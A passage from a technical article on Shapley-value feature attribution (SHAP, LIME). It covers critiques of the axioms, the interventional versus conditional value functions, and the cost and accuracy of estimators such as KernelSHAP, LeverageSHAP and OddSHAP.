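The sickness task can't distinguish the Shapley value from simpler rules, since anyone who divides 2 points equally between two similar symptoms also gets +1 each. The money task is more informative, because an equal split would give $2.50 to each of the two men who contributed. But participants in both tasks had to divide up a total, so efficiency was taken for granted. They also knew exactly how the payoffs worked, while users of SHAP usually don't know exactly how the model works. Lundberg and Lee explicitly assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. The results support the Shapley value as an account of how people share credit in small, transparent problems, but the tasks didn't test whether it helps anyone understand an opaque model.

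Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite two studies of how people use SHAP. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A 2019 experiment by Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Do the axioms fit the user's question?

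Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that the axioms are better suited to dividing a payoff than to explaining a prediction. They single out additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models, and quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" but less innocuous than the other axioms. It is not clear why the explanation of one model should constrain the explanation of its sum with another.

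Young's theorem partly answers this objection because it derives the same values without assuming additivity. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value but keeps efficiency and symmetry must also reject consistency, which is harder to give up. For example, splitting the total equally among features that aren't dummies violates consistency. If two features in an additive model contribute 1 and 3, each gets 2. If the second feature's contribution then falls to 1, the first feature's score falls from 2 to 1, even though its own contribution hasn't changed.

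A more troublesome example is a model that multiplies its features. Suppose the features are independent and average zero. The expected output is then zero unless every feature is known, so each feature receives the same share, f(x)/d. If the values are 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Efficiency and symmetry alone determine this answer, so it doesn't depend on additivity. It is a reasonable division of credit, since the expected output would be zero if any one feature were unknown. But it is useless as a guide to what would change the output. Adding 0.1 to the smallest value raises the output by 50%, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by 1%.

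The same mismatch can arise with a single feature, where there is no credit to divide among features. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. She might conclude that a higher x would increase her output, but 2 is already the maximum.

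People also tend to select among causes instead of averaging over them. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If it has both mutations, neither was necessary, and according to the philosopher Peter Lipton we prefer to cite the temperature. Treating each factor as present or absent gives a Shapley value of 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature still ranks first, but a third of the credit goes to the mutations, which Lipton would leave out.

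A separate line of criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and would stop doing so if any feature were dropped from it. It proves that, for functions of true-or-false inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that these problems arise because Shapley values use every coalition, including some that should not count in an explanation.

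When A is 1 and B is 0, B is logically irrelevant to "A OR B" because A = 1 guarantees the result by itself. But if all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, B's Shapley value is −1/8, because learning that B is 0 lowers the expected result from 3/4 to 1/2 if A is still unknown. Giving B a nonzero value is a mistake if the user wants to know what guarantees the prediction, but not if she wants to know how each input shifts the expected result. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of several conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

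### What one number per feature hides

Giving each feature only one number loses information, even for a user who wants to divide credit. Suppose that a patient with one symptom scored 100 instead of 5, while the scores for both symptoms and for neither stayed at 2 and 0. Fever would then contribute +100 if it came first and −98 if it came second, and its Shapley value would still be +1. If the single-symptom scores were 1, the model would be additive and the value would again be +1. Fumagalli and colleagues show that Shapley values always depend only on the difference between each coalition's output and the output of its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fever alone and cough alone are complements, so their equal scores cancel.

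*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this could conceal discrimination. An imaginary admissions model uses only gender and department, each coded as −1 or 1 and averaging zero. It computes g + d − 2gd and admits applicants who score above zero. A woman (g = 1) who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man (g = −1) who applies to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. Yet both of the woman's Shapley values are zero, because each feature contributes +1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second.

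They found similar cancellation in a decision tree trained on real data to predict whether an office was occupied. For one reading, knowing the light level raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 when the hour was known to be 10. The effects, +0.16 and −0.24, average to −0.04, so light appears almost unimportant even though the prediction depends heavily on it.

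Their remedy is to report a Shapley residual beside each value. The residual measures how far a feature's marginal contributions differ from the constant contribution it would make in an additive model, and it is zero if the feature doesn't interact with any others. If the residual is large, users shouldn't read the value as the feature's independent effect. Computing residuals exactly requires evaluating every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. The paper leaves open whether residuals would help people make better decisions.

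Interaction indices score groups of features as well as single features. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan and others proposed in 2020, scores all groups up to a chosen size so that the total still matches the prediction. For the sickness score with groups of up to two, it gives +5 to fever, +5 to cough and −8 to the pair. A reader can reconstruct all four rows of the table from these three scores.

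A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to score, and those scores can still hide interactions among three or more features. If the index also scores groups of three, a pair's score describes only how its two features combine when nothing else is known. Kumar and colleagues point out that this score can be zero even when the two features interact once a third is known.

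## What stands in for a feature that has been removed?

Most models can't run with missing values, so something has to stand in for each feature outside a coalition. Sarpong and Commey say that the value function, which includes this choice, is often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based attribution. Retraining the model for every coalition, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko first did, avoids the choice, but for d features the scores then describe 2^d models instead of the one in use.

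### Three value functions

Suppose that only the features in a coalition S are known. Let x_S be their values in the input, R the remaining features, and X a random row of the data. Three definitions of v(S) are common:

- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). A single reference input, b, supplies every missing value.
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. Random rows supply the missing values, whatever the known values are, and v(S) is the average output.
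- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only rows that share the known values.

When employment status is removed for a 75-year-old loan applicant, a fixed baseline might enter "employed" every time. The interventional version draws the status from applicants of all ages, so it often produces 75-year-olds in full-time work. The conditional version draws it from other 75-year-olds, most of whom are retired.

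Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they then assumed that the features are independent, which turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. If the model is also linear, replacing removed features with their averages gives the same answer. KernelSHAP uses the independence assumption, so the usual software doesn't compute the quantity they originally defined unless the features are independent. Much of the later dispute is about whether this mismatch was a flaw.

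Interventional SHAP values are averages of fixed-baseline values over many baselines. In practice, the baselines are a sample of B rows, called the background data. KernelSHAP takes all the missing values from the same row, which preserves any dependence among them and breaks only their link to the known values. Some other methods draw each missing feature separately, which can change even the sum of the features' values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is 1/2 over whole rows but 1/4 if each feature is drawn separately, so the values for the input (1, 1) sum to either 1/2 or 3/4.

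A fixed baseline is the simplest of the three, but someone has to choose it. A feature whose value equals the baseline always gets zero, so with an all-black baseline image, no black pixel can receive credit. Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this choice. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline that matches her age and everything else she can't change gives credit only to features she can change. They acknowledge that often no baseline is clearly better than another, and suggest averaging over random baselines when that happens.

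LIME also has to choose a replacement for a removed feature. According to Lundberg and Lee, it uses fixed baselines for images and text, replacing an image patch with an average of neighbouring pixels and setting the count of a deleted word to zero. For tables, it draws each column's value separately, which is closer to the interventional approach. None of these replacements is inherently neutral. For example, a model that recognises elephants might well treat a grey patch as evidence of an elephant.

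### A column and its copy

The difference between the interventional and conditional versions is easiest to see when one feature duplicates another. Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is a copy of x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of zero, and the input being explained is (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
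| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If x₂ is known to be 1, the interventional version still draws x₁ from the whole dataset, so the average output is 0. The conditional version uses only rows where x₂ is 1, and in those rows x₁ and the output are also 1.

In the interventional column, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (1/2, 1/2). The interventional values describe which features the function uses, while the conditional values describe how much information each feature gives about the function's output.

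Two other models make identical predictions on this data:

| Model | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Conditional SHAP gives the three models the same attributions because it depends only on their outputs for realistic inputs, whereas interventional SHAP can give them different attributions because it also runs them on inputs like (1, −1), which never occur in the data.

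A strong correlation has nearly the same effect as an exact copy. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature averages zero and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1 for x₁ and about 2.5 each for x₂ and x₃.

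### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue from the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1 and predict the output, but overwriting x₂ just before the program runs does not change the output. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of the program should describe the effect of setting its inputs, which is what the interventional formula does. The formula requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, only that the program's inputs determine its output.

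On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already the right quantity, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average made it worse.

Shapley values can give credit to an unused feature and still satisfy the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model. In the conditional column above, learning x₂ raises v from 0 to 1, so x₂ isn't a dummy in that game even though f ignores it.

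Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. The interventional values were much closer to this standard. But for a linear model that product is the interventional Shapley value, so the test was almost bound to favour the interventional version.

### The case for respecting the data

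Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the best guess in that it has the smallest expected squared error. KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent, which they rarely are in real data, so the paper warns that its explanations may be very wrong, even for a linear model. In the paper's simulations, methods that model the dependence were more accurate, but accuracy was measured against the conditional values, so this evidence is as circular as that of Janzing and colleagues.

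The stronger argument against the interventional version is that it can run the model on unrealistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show a handwritten digit with some pixels kept and the rest taken from other digits. The results don't look like digits. Kumar and colleagues describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the first two values are known and a random row supplies the third, the third value will almost certainly not be the product of the first two. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate, yet that output still affects the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

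Frye and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with a known answer. Each row had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. An outlier detector identified these rows with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give its five highest scores to those five readings. Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers at very low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP did worse because it mixed values from different rows, which created new outliers. The detector therefore often flagged a row even when none of the five abnormal readings was present.

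This is better evidence than a comparison with one side's own formula, although the task suits the conditional version because the rows are abnormal only in how their features depend on one another, and the interventional version breaks that dependence. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of the data, which users rarely do.

In their second experiment, they trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding an answer agreed with the average of its conditional SHAP values over the data. So as a model approaches the best possible predictor, conditional values come to describe how informative each feature is about the outcome itself.

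LIME's altered copies can be just as unrealistic. Because these explanations rely on such inputs, someone can also build a harmful model that looks harmless under them.

### Credit for features the model ignores

The main objection to conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional value of BMI was zero for everyone, but its conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with the other features. Including BMI in the explanation also reduced the importance of those features.

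This could help an auditor. If a lender removes a sensitive feature but keeps close substitutes for it, a conditional explanation that includes the sensitive feature can reveal the connection. Chen and colleagues point out that simply checking correlations could also do this. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the same behaviour a hazard, because an auditor might conclude that a model uses a feature that it doesn't use.

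A feature's score can also move in the wrong direction, falling when an increase in the feature raises the output. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model computes 100x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The combination (0, 0) never occurs and the other three are equally likely. The conditional Shapley value of y is about +16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). It is higher when y = 0 because y = 0 implies that x = 1, which adds 100 to the output, whereas y = 1 adds only 1.

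Kumar and colleagues show that the scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose that fever and cough are both rare and unrelated. A patient whose symptoms are unknown then almost certainly has neither, so the conditional value function is nearly the same as the table of sickness scores, and fever's value is about +1. If the analyst adds a column that duplicates cough and that the model ignores, fever comes after at least one of the two cough columns in two thirds of the orderings. Its value becomes 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × (−3) = −1/3, a change of sign for the same model and patient.

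The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. The simplest method is to average over the rows that match the known values, but when measurements are precise, the input itself may be the only match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique in the data, all the features get equal scores, whatever the model computes. Even a tiny amount of noise in the data can cause this. Counting similar rows as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar a row must be. Aas and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of the features, while Frye and colleagues train a neural network to generate realistic missing values or to predict v(S) directly. Any error in these models carries over to the explanation.

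### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the same prediction has many Shapley values, so the theorem that only one rule satisfies the axioms doesn't single out an explanation. In their preprint, they call the uniqueness result "meaningless" in this setting. In the 2020 published version, they call it "inapplicable", which is more accurate because the theorem is correct but applies only once someone has chosen a value function. They prefer the fixed baseline and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself, but the proof doesn't determine which baseline to use.

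Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of version depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each version of the SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the formula, since in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average.

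*True to the Model or True to the Data?* also describes a case where the model is only used to study something else. The data consisted of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group, which placed more of the 40 genes near the top of the ranking.

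However, using a different model made the conditional version unnecessary. Interventional SHAP gave similar results when applied to elastic net, a form of regression that shares its coefficients among correlated features. Elastic net took seconds to fit, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

The distinction between the two purposes is useful, but it doesn't remove either objection. A user who wants an explanation that is true to the model may still object if it depends on impossible inputs. Conversely, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) warns that conditional values may respect the data but be less faithful to the model.

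### Why neither version predicts the effect of a change

The intervention in interventional SHAP is a change to the numbers that enter the program. Janzing and colleagues stress that they make no claim about causes outside the computer, though the name can suggest one. If an applicant's income rises, her debt-to-income ratio falls, but interventional SHAP treats the two columns as if either could change alone. Conditional SHAP accounts for the connection, but only as a correlation, which is the same whether income affects the ratio or the ratio affects income.

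*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a fourth value function, the expected output if someone set the features in S in the real world and their effects spread to the other features. In the copied-column example, with f = x₁, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the values are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting either one to 1 makes the output 1, and the values are (1/2, 1/2). The data and the model are identical in both cases, so finding the right values requires outside knowledge about which feature causes which.

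Even with that knowledge, the scores describe changes in the prediction, which may differ from changes in the outcome. If a model predicts flu partly from sneezing, a medicine that stops the sneezing will lower the predicted probability of flu without curing the flu.

### Recent work on the choice

The interventional version is more common in practice. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) attributes this to the difficulty of sampling from conditional distributions. But it also shows that a feature the model depends on can have an interventional value of zero for every realistic input. Conditional values can also be much harder to compute exactly, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves for decision trees and some other models.

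Users can't always tell from a method's name which version they have. TreeSHAP, the fast method for decision trees, has an older variant that estimates missing values from the share of training rows that reach each part of a tree. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the interventional ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default. The paper develops statistical methods for the conditional version but treats the choice between the two as unsettled.

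Other recent proposals add information about how the features are related. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model in which one feature is calculated from another. When the value function applies that relationship only from the source to the derived feature, half of the derived feature's interventional credit moves to the source. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric Shapley values to genetic data, using only coalitions that fit an assumed causal structure. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that theoretical criteria for choosing a value function are recent, and describes a mathematical alternative to conditional averages that also accounts for dependence between features.

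Users can also reduce the disagreement by changing what counts as a feature. Aas and colleagues suggest combining the scores of features that depend on one another. In the copied-column example, x₁ and x₂ together get 1 under both versions. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two versions always agree for such factors, but users would first have to find them.

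## How many model evaluations does one explanation need?

Computing exact Shapley values for a model with d features requires its output for all 2^d coalitions. Estimators instead evaluate a few hundred to several thousand coalitions, so their results have some error. With the same number of evaluations, the best recent estimators can be many times more accurate than older ones. LIME evaluates the model once for each altered copy of the input, and the user chooses the number of copies.

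### The cost formula

For Shapley values, the total number of model evaluations is

evaluations = m × B × n

where m is the number of coalitions for each prediction, B is the number of background rows, and n is the number of predictions to explain. The factor B appears because the interventional v(S) is an average output, which takes one evaluation per background row. With a fixed baseline, B is 1.

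The documentation of SHAP gives KernelSHAP's default number of coalitions as 2d + 2,048, which is 2,088 for a table with 20 columns. With 100 background rows and 1,000 predictions to explain, the total is 2,088 × 100 × 1,000 = 208.8 million evaluations. These are ordinary settings. The guidance for one package on CRAN, the main archive for the programming language R, is to explain up to 1,000 rows and use up to 500 as background data. If the model took a millisecond per row and handled one row at a time, the job would take 58 hours. At a tenth of a second per row, it would take eight months. (Most models can process many rows at once, which reduces the time but not the count.)

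The easiest factor to cut is B. SHAP's documentation advises users with larger problems to summarise the background data by clustering, or to use a single reference value. Ten summary rows would reduce the example to about 21 million evaluations. Replacing the background data changes the value function and therefore the Shapley values themselves, so evaluating more coalitions can't correct the difference. If the background rows are a random sample of the data, the error they cause shrinks with the square root of B, so going from 100 rows to ten makes it about three times larger.

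### Why exact values need every coalition

Every feature's Shapley value depends on every coalition's output. In the formula for φᵢ, v(S) always has a nonzero weight, which is (|S| − 1)! · (d − |S|)! / d! when feature i is in S and −|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! when it isn't.

Suppose we have evaluated every coalition except one. If the model could be any function, two models could give identical results in all those evaluations but differ on the last coalition, and their Shapley values would then differ. No method can distinguish the two models without the last evaluation, so computing exact values requires all 2^d evaluations.

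Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, which is fewer than KernelSHAP's default budget. Thirty features have 2^30 (about 1.07 billion). At one millisecond per model evaluation, a single explanation would then take 12 days, even with one background row. By default, the R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values only for up to eight features.

Knowing the model's structure can reduce the number of evaluations needed. For an additive model with d features, the empty coalition and the d single-feature coalitions are enough, which makes d + 1 in total. Fast exact methods also exist for decision trees.

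Shapley values can be estimated from a sample of coalitions because most coalitions individually have very little effect on them. With ten features, the output for a coalition of five has a weight of 1/1,260 or −1/1,260 in each Shapley value, so an error of 1 in that output changes each value by less than 0.001.

### What LIME's sample size buys

LIME evaluates the model once per altered copy, so an explanation that uses N copies needs N evaluations. The count has no factor B because LIME draws a single replacement for each missing value instead of averaging over many. With 5,000 copies each, 1,000 explanations take 5 million evaluations, about a fortieth as many as in the KernelSHAP example.

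Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME's running time doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. They report that LIME took under three seconds for a random forest with N = 5,000 and ten minutes for an Inception image, which is at least 200 times longer. That works out at less than 0.6 milliseconds per copy for the random forest, and about 0.12 seconds per copy for Inception if they used the same N, which they don't state.

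A smaller N saves time but makes the coefficients noisier. Suppose half the copies of a document contain a certain word, all copies have equal weight, and the model's output varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to that word. The word's coefficient is the difference between two averages of N/2 outputs each, so its standard error is 2 × 0.2/√N. If the true coefficient is 0.03, LIME would get the sign wrong in about 23% of runs with 100 copies, in 5% with 500, and almost never with 5,000.

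A word with a coefficient of 0.3 would be safe even with 100 copies. A user who wants only the one or two strongest features can therefore use a much smaller N than one who wants to rank ten.

### Sampling the orderings

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value directly from its definition as an average over orderings. It picks a random ordering, starts with no features, adds them one at a time in that order and records each change in the output. It then repeats this for more orderings and averages the changes for each feature.

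Each ordering passes through d + 1 coalitions. The empty and full coalitions are always the same, so each ordering after the first requires evaluating only d − 1 new coalitions, or about d, and gives one marginal contribution for each feature. Sampling each feature separately, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did, takes about twice as many evaluations, because each marginal contribution needs two of its own. The marginal contributions within an ordering add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so estimates averaged over complete orderings satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orderings are used.

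The standard error is the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orderings. In the sickness-score example, fever contributes +5 or −3 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 4. After 100 random orderings, the standard error is 0.4. Reducing it to 0.04 takes 10,000 orderings.

The permutation method in SHAP removes much of this error by following each ordering forwards and then backwards. For fever and cough, one pass gives +5 and the other −3, so the average over a single cycle is exactly +1. According to the documentation, one cycle is exact for any model whose interactions involve no more than two features. In each pass, an interaction between two features goes entirely to whichever comes second. Reversing the ordering gives it to the other feature, so averaging the two passes splits it equally, as the Shapley value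 does.

For an interaction among three features, a cycle assigns half of the effect to the first feature and half to the last. The middle feature gets nothing instead of a third, so the method has to average over several cycles. Each cycle takes 2(d + 1) evaluations per background row, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one cycle takes 4,200 evaluations.

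### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each model output helps estimate at most two features' values per ordering. KernelSHAP uses every output to estimate all d values at once, by fitting the Shapley-kernel regression to a sample of coalitions drawn with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights.

The SHAP library relies less on random sampling than this suggests. Musco and Witter explain that it evaluates all coalitions of a given size if the budget is large enough. With 20 features and the default budget of 2,088, it can include all 40 coalitions with one feature present or one missing, and all 380 with two present or two missing. The other 1,668 are a random sample of coalitions of the remaining sizes.

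Since version 0.47.0, the library's KernelSHAP selects ten features by default before the final fit. In a table with 20 columns, at most ten therefore get nonzero scores unless the user changes this setting.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one with ten features and one with 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. With the same number of model evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate than sampling each feature separately, particularly with a Lasso penalty.

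Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, explain why the regression helps. They show that KernelSHAP and many other estimators have approximately the same form: the Shapley value of a surrogate for v, plus a correction that is a weighted average of the surrogate's errors on the sampled coalitions. The mean squared error is approximately the variance of one term of that average, divided by the number of sampled coalitions, m. Quadrupling m therefore halves the typical error for any of these estimators, but the variance is much smaller for some than for others. Using a surrogate closer to v or changing which coalitions are sampled can reduce it.

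The maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimator works without a surrogate. For each feature, it subtracts a weighted average of the outputs without that feature from a weighted average of the outputs with it, so it uses every evaluation for every feature. But the two averages come from different coalitions, so the effects of the other features cancel only approximately, which adds noise. KernelSHAP's linear surrogate accounts for each feature's separate effect, so only interactions cause error.

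### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Most implementations of KernelSHAP also use paired sampling: whenever they evaluate a coalition S, they evaluate its complement Sᶜ, the coalition of all the other features. Researchers knew for years that this greatly improves accuracy, but had no general explanation. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues provide one by splitting the value function into two parts:

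v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2

v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

The two parts add up to v(S). Replacing a coalition by its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. For the sickness score, they are:

| Symptoms present | Score | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| fever only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| cough only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| neither | 0 | −1 | 1 |

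In the odd part, fever contributes +1 whether it comes first or second. In the even part, it contributes +4 if it comes first and −4 if it comes second, which averages to zero. So fever's Shapley value of +1 comes entirely from the odd part.

The same cancellation happens in every model. If P is the set of features before i in an ordering, adding i changes the output from v(P) to v(P ∪ {i}). In the reverse ordering, the features that came after i now come before it, so adding i changes the output from v((P ∪ {i})ᶜ) to v(Pᶜ). For an even function, this is a change from v(P ∪ {i}) to v(P), which cancels the first change. Since every ordering has a reverse, the Shapley values of the even part are all zero.

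The even part can still disturb an estimate based on a sample. Suppose a fitted formula misses the odd part of v by o and the even part by e on some coalition. Its total error is o + e there and e − o on the complement. If the sample contains both coalitions, which have the same kernel weight, the squared errors add up to 2o² + 2e². This sum has no term in oe, so the regression splits into independent fits of the odd and even parts. If the sample contains only one of the coalitions, the squared error includes the term 2oe, and errors in the even part affect the coefficients.

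We can code each feature as +1/2 when present and −1/2 when absent. Replacing a coalition by its complement then reverses every sign, so the formula's feature terms are odd and its constant is even. With paired sampling, the coefficients therefore depend only on the odd part of v.

The same coding shows what happens to an interaction between two features. If it adds 1 to the output when both are present, and x and y are their codes, it equals

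(x + 1/2)(y + 1/2) = x/2 + y/2 + xy + 1/4

The terms x/2 and y/2 give each feature half of the interaction, which is its Shapley share. The product xy is even because it stays the same when both signs reverse, so pairing removes it.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended this to models with larger interactions by proving that paired KernelSHAP always gives the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features. With 20 features, that regression has 190 extra terms, which paired KernelSHAP doesn't have to fit.

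With pairing, m evaluations give only m/2 separate observations of the odd part. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing isn't guaranteed to help, but in their tests with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

### LeverageSHAP and the choice of coalition sizes

KernelSHAP draws coalitions using a heuristic that favours very small and very large ones, which have the highest kernel weights. With 20 features, it draws a coalition of one feature about five times as often as a coalition of ten.

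Musco and Witter replaced this rule with one based on leverage, which measures how much a regression's fitted formula depends on a particular data point. Calculating the leverage of every coalition would normally mean listing all 2^d coalitions, but they proved that the leverage of a coalition of s features is proportional to 1/C(d, s), so all coalition sizes have the same total leverage. Their estimator, LeverageSHAP, picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size, and adjusts the regression weights to match. It can also use paired sampling and avoid drawing the same coalition twice.

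For any chosen accuracy, sampling a number of coalitions roughly proportional to d · log d guarantees, with high probability, that the fitted formula is nearly as close to v as the best linear formula. KernelSHAP had no such guarantee for a limited sample when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, though later work supplied one. The guarantee is weaker when v is far from linear, because it limits the error relative to the best linear formula's error, which is large in that case.

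In experiments, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. The improvement was largest when there were few coalitions per feature and when the values v(S) were noisy. Noisy values are common in practice because users usually estimate v(S) from a limited number of background rows.

### Surrogates that include interactions

LeverageSHAP still uses a linear surrogate, so larger interactions remain a source of error. PolySHAP adds terms for chosen groups of features to the regression. After the fit, it divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members and adds each share to that member's own coefficient. If the regression includes all 2^d coalitions, the result is exact, whichever groups the user chooses.

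PolySHAP is difficult to compute because it can have many terms. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and 101 features have 5,050 pairs and 166,650 groups of three. The method needs more coalitions than terms, and the regression time grows with the square of the number of terms.

RegressionMSR avoids listing the interactions. Witter, Liu and Musco introduced it in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict v(S) from the list of features in S, then calculates the ensemble's exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP, the fast method for trees. Errors in the trees' predictions would make these values wrong, even with unlimited model evaluations. RegressionMSR therefore applies MSR to the differences between v and the trees' predictions, and adds the result to the trees' Shapley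 values. MSR is noisy when applied directly to v, but if the trees fit well, the differences are small and so is the noise.

OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues' paper at the ICML conference in 2026, combines these ideas:

1. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and calculates the odd part of v for each pair.
2. It trains an ensemble of trees on the results and uses it to identify the strongest odd interactions.
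3. It fits a regression with one term for each feature and one for each of these interactions, then calculates the Shapley values of the fitted formula.

The interaction terms are products of an odd number of features, each coded by its sign. OddSHAP leaves out products of two or four features because they would only use up part of the budget. By default, it allows one term for every ten coalitions. If the budget is less than ten coalitions per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

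### How the estimators compare

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 features. They explained 30 predictions of each, with a budget of roughly 100 coalitions per feature. DistilBERT, a language model, classified film reviews, while the other three models in this table are tree ensembles trained on tabular data:

| Mean squared error | DistilBERT | Cancer | NHANES | Crime |
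|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 | 30 | 79 | 101 |
| Coalitions | 1,440 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
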